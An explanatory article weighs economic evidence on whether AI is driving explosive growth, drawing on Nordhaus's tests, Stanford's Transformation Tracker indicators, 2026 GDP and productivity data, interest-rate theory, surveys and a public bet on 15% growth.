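In one of Nordhaus's simulations, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income reached about 80%. At the recent trend, the United States would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. The other positive test gave a date more than a century away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

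His dates are less reliable than his conclusion, because he extended past trends in a straight line, which assumes away the acceleration he was looking for. In the hyperbolic economy whose growth rate starts at 2% and which would reach infinity in year 50, the growth rate has risen to 4% by year 25. An economist who extended that rise in a straight line would expect growth to take another 200 years to reach 20%, but it would take only 20 years.

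Capital's share has kept rising. In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 52.7% of the output of American businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). At Nordhaus's trend of 0.47 points a year, the remaining 47.3% would take another 70 years to reach 80%. But a falling labour share doesn't prove that machines are replacing people, since higher profit margins also lower it. Profits per unit of output at American companies outside finance rose by 18.7% over the year.

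### Stanford's twelve indicators

A Stanford group that includes the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Philip Trammell has turned three of the six tests into a regularly updated scoreboard, the Transformation Tracker. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) describes how it works. The scoreboard tracks productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. The group dropped the elasticity of substitution and hidden productivity because nobody publishes timely, consistent estimates of them.

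It dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could rise or fall during a transformation, which makes it hard to interpret. Early on, firms might pile up equipment before it produces much, which raises the ratio. Later, each machine would produce more and more, which lowers it. Nordhaus avoided the later fall by counting a better computer as more capital.

The new indicators include energy use, interest rates and the share of a product's price that goes to capital along its whole supply chain. Suppose a $100 phone costs $30 in wages and $50 in parts, leaving $20 for the factory's owners. If the makers of the parts pay $20 of their $50 to workers and keep $30, capital receives $50 of the $100. If capital's share reached 100%, machines would be making the product, its parts and its materials without workers, like the self-copying machines in growth models.

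The researchers fit a straight-line trend to each indicator, typically from 1997 to 2019, and measure how far and for how long the indicator tends to deviate from it. They then simulate many possible paths after 2019, with the same pattern of deviations around the indicator's 2010 trend value, to estimate the range of what could have happened without a transformation. An actual one-year average above 95% of the simulated ones counts as strong evidence of a transformation, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as evidence against.

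The reading of 1 July 2026 was:

| Evidence for a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of total factor productivity and of output per hour; capital's share along the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry; energy use |
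| Against | None |

The researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". But six of the 12 indicators are above the 80th percentile, while only two or three would be expected by chance. If the indicators were independent, six or more would be that high only about 2% of the time.

The indicators are not independent, since several measure the same shift towards software and computers. The range also starts from 2010, so an indicator that rose steadily until 2019 and then stopped could still count as evidence. The researchers chose this range deliberately because they regard a long upward trend as evidence in itself. Both strong readings continue trends much older than today's AI systems. They suggest that the economy has been moving for decades in the direction the theory predicts, but not that it has recently sped up.

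### Four percent growth

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the economy grew by a little over 1% in those three months.

Quarterly growth rates are very noisy. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports annual rates of 0.1% in early 2025, 4% in the next quarter and 0.2% at the end of that year. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%, and the revision to 4.3% added almost half of a normal year's growth rate.

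Productivity figures are also less striking over longer periods.

| Output per hour, American business outside farming | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| End of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| End of 2007 to the end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

Output per hour has grown clearly faster since 2019 than it did in the 2010s, and is about 5% higher than it would be if growth had stayed at 1.5%. But the growth rate since 2019 is close to the average since 1947, and nearly half of the period came before ChatGPT. Manufacturing output per hour fell by 0.1% over the latest year, so the gains came from other sectors. We would expect this if AI mainly helped office workers, but it doesn't prove that AI did.

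### Buying computers and using them

Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, credits AI investment and consumer spending for this growth. AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to American growth over the year to September, according to a Business Today report linked in EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Nonfarm business output grew by 2.6% over the same period, so AI-related capital spending could account for about half of the growth.

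This doesn't mean that AI has made the economy more productive. A $10 billion data centre adds to GDP while people build it, even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for it. If much of the equipment comes from abroad, the boost to GDP is smaller than the spending. Buying $1 billion of chips from Taiwan adds $1 billion to both investment and imports. Statisticians subtract imports, so American GDP stays the same.

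Investment also adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If AI spending rises from 2% to 3% of GDP, it adds about a point to growth that year, but if it then stays at 3%, it adds almost nothing. To keep adding 1.39 points a year, its share of GDP would have to rise by another 7 percentage points within five years. Unless the new computers make the rest of the economy more productive, the boom raises the level of GDP but not its long-run growth rate.

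The investment and productivity figures can still both be right, because the first record who bought the output and the second record how many hours of work went into it. Hours rose by only 0.2% over the year, so almost all the growth in business output came from higher output per hour. That increase could come from AI, from more equipment of any kind per worker, or from firms putting off hiring while they see what AI can do. Total factor productivity removes the effect of extra equipment, and Stanford's researchers saw no break in it in July.

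Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, expects the effect to come later. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (Zhao, 2026) reports a September discussion at Harvard in which he said that current models, used as people already use them, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over the next decade. Firms would first have to reorganise, as they did with earlier technologies. If he is right, flat productivity figures today are weak evidence against a later acceleration.

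### What lenders should demand

Interest rates could rise before growth does, because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer soon has little reason to save and would rather borrow and spend now. If most people expected explosive growth, lenders would demand a high return, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise today. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab credits Chow and colleagues (2025) with formalising this argument.

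Economists usually write it as the Ramsey formula:

r = ρ + θ·g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of people's consumption, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to someone as they get richer. If θ is 1, doubling a person's income halves what an extra dollar is worth to them. Setting ρ at 1% gives these rates:

| Expected growth | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
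|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 15% | 16% | 31% |

People who feared that AI would kill everyone would also save less, since they might not live to spend the money. A 5% annual risk of extinction would add about 5 percentage points to the interest rate. High rates could therefore mean that lenders expect either rapid growth or extinction, while low rates would suggest that they expect neither.

No government bond pays anything like 16% after inflation, so lenders clearly do not regard explosive growth as certain and imminent. It is much harder to tell whether they consider it possible. Suppose people expect 2% growth for five years, followed either by five more years at 2% or by five years at 15%. With θ at 1, the formula gives these real rates on a ten-year loan:

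| Chance of 15% growth after five years | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.7% |
| 100% | 9.5% |

A 20% chance of explosive growth raises the real interest rate by only one percentage point, because lenders care most about the future in which they stay relatively poor and need the money. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move real rates by as much, so the tracker's mild reading in July could reflect either a modest chance of explosive growth or something unrelated to AI.

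### Why bond markets might miss it

The formula has performed poorly in ordinary times. Ten-year real interest rates in the United States fell below zero in 2012 and again in 2020, although hardly anyone expected Americans to get steadily poorer. Across several rich countries, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth, but the data begin only between 1985 and 1999. They cover few separate ten-year periods, and none with explosive growth.

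The formula also treats everyone as one person who shares in the growth. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly all of the extra income goes to owners of capital. A worker who expects to lose her job to AI has good reason to save more, and more saving pushes interest rates down. New products could have a similar effect. If AI led to treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might save today to afford them.

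Investors may also be wrong. Those who foresee the explosion may not correct the price by betting on higher rates, because they could lose money for years before being proved right, and the winnings would arrive when they were already rich.

Another way to test what investors believe is to see how markets react when AI improves. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. If the releases had made investors expect explosive growth, yields should have risen. On the standard theory, the fall means investors either expected less growth than before or thought extreme outcomes less likely.

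But bond prices react only to surprises, so a strong model can lower yields if investors had expected an even stronger one. There were also few major releases in those two years. Today's models are much more capable, so the result is better evidence of what investors believed in 2024 than of what they believe now.

### Executives and forecasters

For a paper published in early 2026, Ivan Yotzov and co-authors surveyed more than 5,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, firms expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Executives know their own firms better than national statisticians do, but they have no special insight into what the next AI models will be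 able to do.

How much AI experts and economists disagree depends on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute found that about four in five people in each group thought the world would look little different by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The question was not about GDP, and a country could probably grow at 5% a year while looking much the same. In a separate analysis, the institute listed reasons why growth might stay modest, including scarce energy and chips, and the decades it took electricity and computers to raise productivity.

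Forecasts of growth itself differ much more. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that the two sides stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that they start from different beliefs about how the world changes, not about AI. Someone who thinks of growth as 2% a year for the past 150 years needs stronger evidence to expect 20% than someone who thinks of it as accelerating since the Stone Age.

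Even the boldest forecasts sometimes imply less growth than they seem to. Anthropic's Jack Clark argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions, and called the prospect outlandish. Reaching that level from roughly $33 trillion in late 2026 would take growth of 7–8% a year, or less in real terms if the $44 trillion includes inflation. The economist Gad Levanon expects 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession.

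### A bet on 15 percent

In August 2026 five people bet a total of $300,000 on whether American growth will jump. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), those betting on fast growth win if inflation-adjusted American GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within one year, and does so by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on this happening, while the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it.

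The parties wrote the rule to prevent easy wins. Growth counts only from the highest level recorded at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession would not qualify. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 85 and then recovered to 100, it would have grown almost 18% from its low but not at all from its peak. Only humans count toward the population, even if statisticians one day include AI systems in it. The bet ends as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter, and later revisions do not reopen it.

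At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if it has a 20% chance of winning. That number is a compromise between people who disagree, so it may not be anyone's actual estimate. It may also understate the optimists' confidence, because they would win money when the whole country was much richer and an extra dollar would probably matter less to them. MacAskill avoids part of this problem because Moll would pay any winnings to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

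In November, EconoTimes described a later version of the bet, with different stakes, in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel backs fast growth and Robin Hanson bets against it. Hanson's work on growth modes suggested that the economy might one day double in weeks, so his doubts are presumably more about when fast growth will come than whether it can.

The threshold is so high that the fast-growth side would still lose if growth per person rose to 8% a year and stayed there, which would double incomes in nine years. Even the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, with 15.4% GDP growth in the year to 2030, could fall just above or just below the threshold after adjusting for population growth. The 4–5% baseline of Moll and Imas is at most a third of the threshold.

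### How much warning each test gives

Output growth can reveal a large break quickly but a small one only slowly. Suppose growth normally averages 2% a year and random ups and downs typically move it by 1.5 points. This is how long growth would usually have to continue at a higher rate before its average stood out from 95% of what chance would produce:

| New growth rate | Time needed |
|---|---|
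| 2.5% | 24 years |
| 3% | 6 years |
| 5% | 8 months |
| 15% | One quarter |

Accelerating growth is hard to detect early. Suppose AI adds 0.25 points to a baseline growth rate of 2% this year, and its contribution doubles every year. For the first three years, the extra growth would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations. Four years from now, total growth would reach 6%, which would clearly stand out, and two years later it would reach 18%.

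Capital's share of income is probably an even slower signal, because it has been rising for decades and a faster rise would take years to distinguish from that trend. Interest rates could in principle move a decade before a break, but only if investors see it coming. Job figures may be a better early sign. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP to track employment by workers' age and by how exposed their occupation is to AI. A fall in hiring of young programmers could show up there long before it affected GDP, but it would show only that AI was replacing some workers, which doesn't mean that growth is about to jump.

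The earliest signs should come from AI laboratories, where researchers can measure whether each model speeds up work on the next. But these signs are the most weakly linked to the rest of the economy, because a feedback loop in software might not spread beyond software.

### What GDP would miss

All tests based on output can miss some gains, because GDP measures what people pay for. Someone who used to pay a lawyer $300 for a letter may now get an equally good one from a $20 chatbot subscription, leaving her with the letter and an extra $280. Unless statisticians record the chatbot's letter as a much cheaper version of the lawyer's, GDP may show only that she bought less legal advice. When she spends the $280 on something else, measured output recovers, but it may never show that she is better off.

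The Nobel laureate Michael Spence argues in *Now you see it, now you don’t* (Khanna, 2026) that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics.

Nordhaus found a partial way to check. If computers are better than the statistics record, firms that buy them will seem to produce more from the same inputs, which will raise their measured productivity. He looked for such a rise outside information technology and found no broad one up to 2014. The same check should work for AI tools that firms use today, but it cannot detect gains that go straight to consumers, such as free medical advice or a better tutor, because these are not inputs to another product.

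The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to fill this gap with GDP-B, its project to measure benefits that GDP leaves out. GDP-B could reveal a large rise in welfare that official growth figures miss. It would be less useful for detecting a singularity, because the models that predict one need machines to produce more machines, chips and power stations, which GDP already counts because people buy and sell them.
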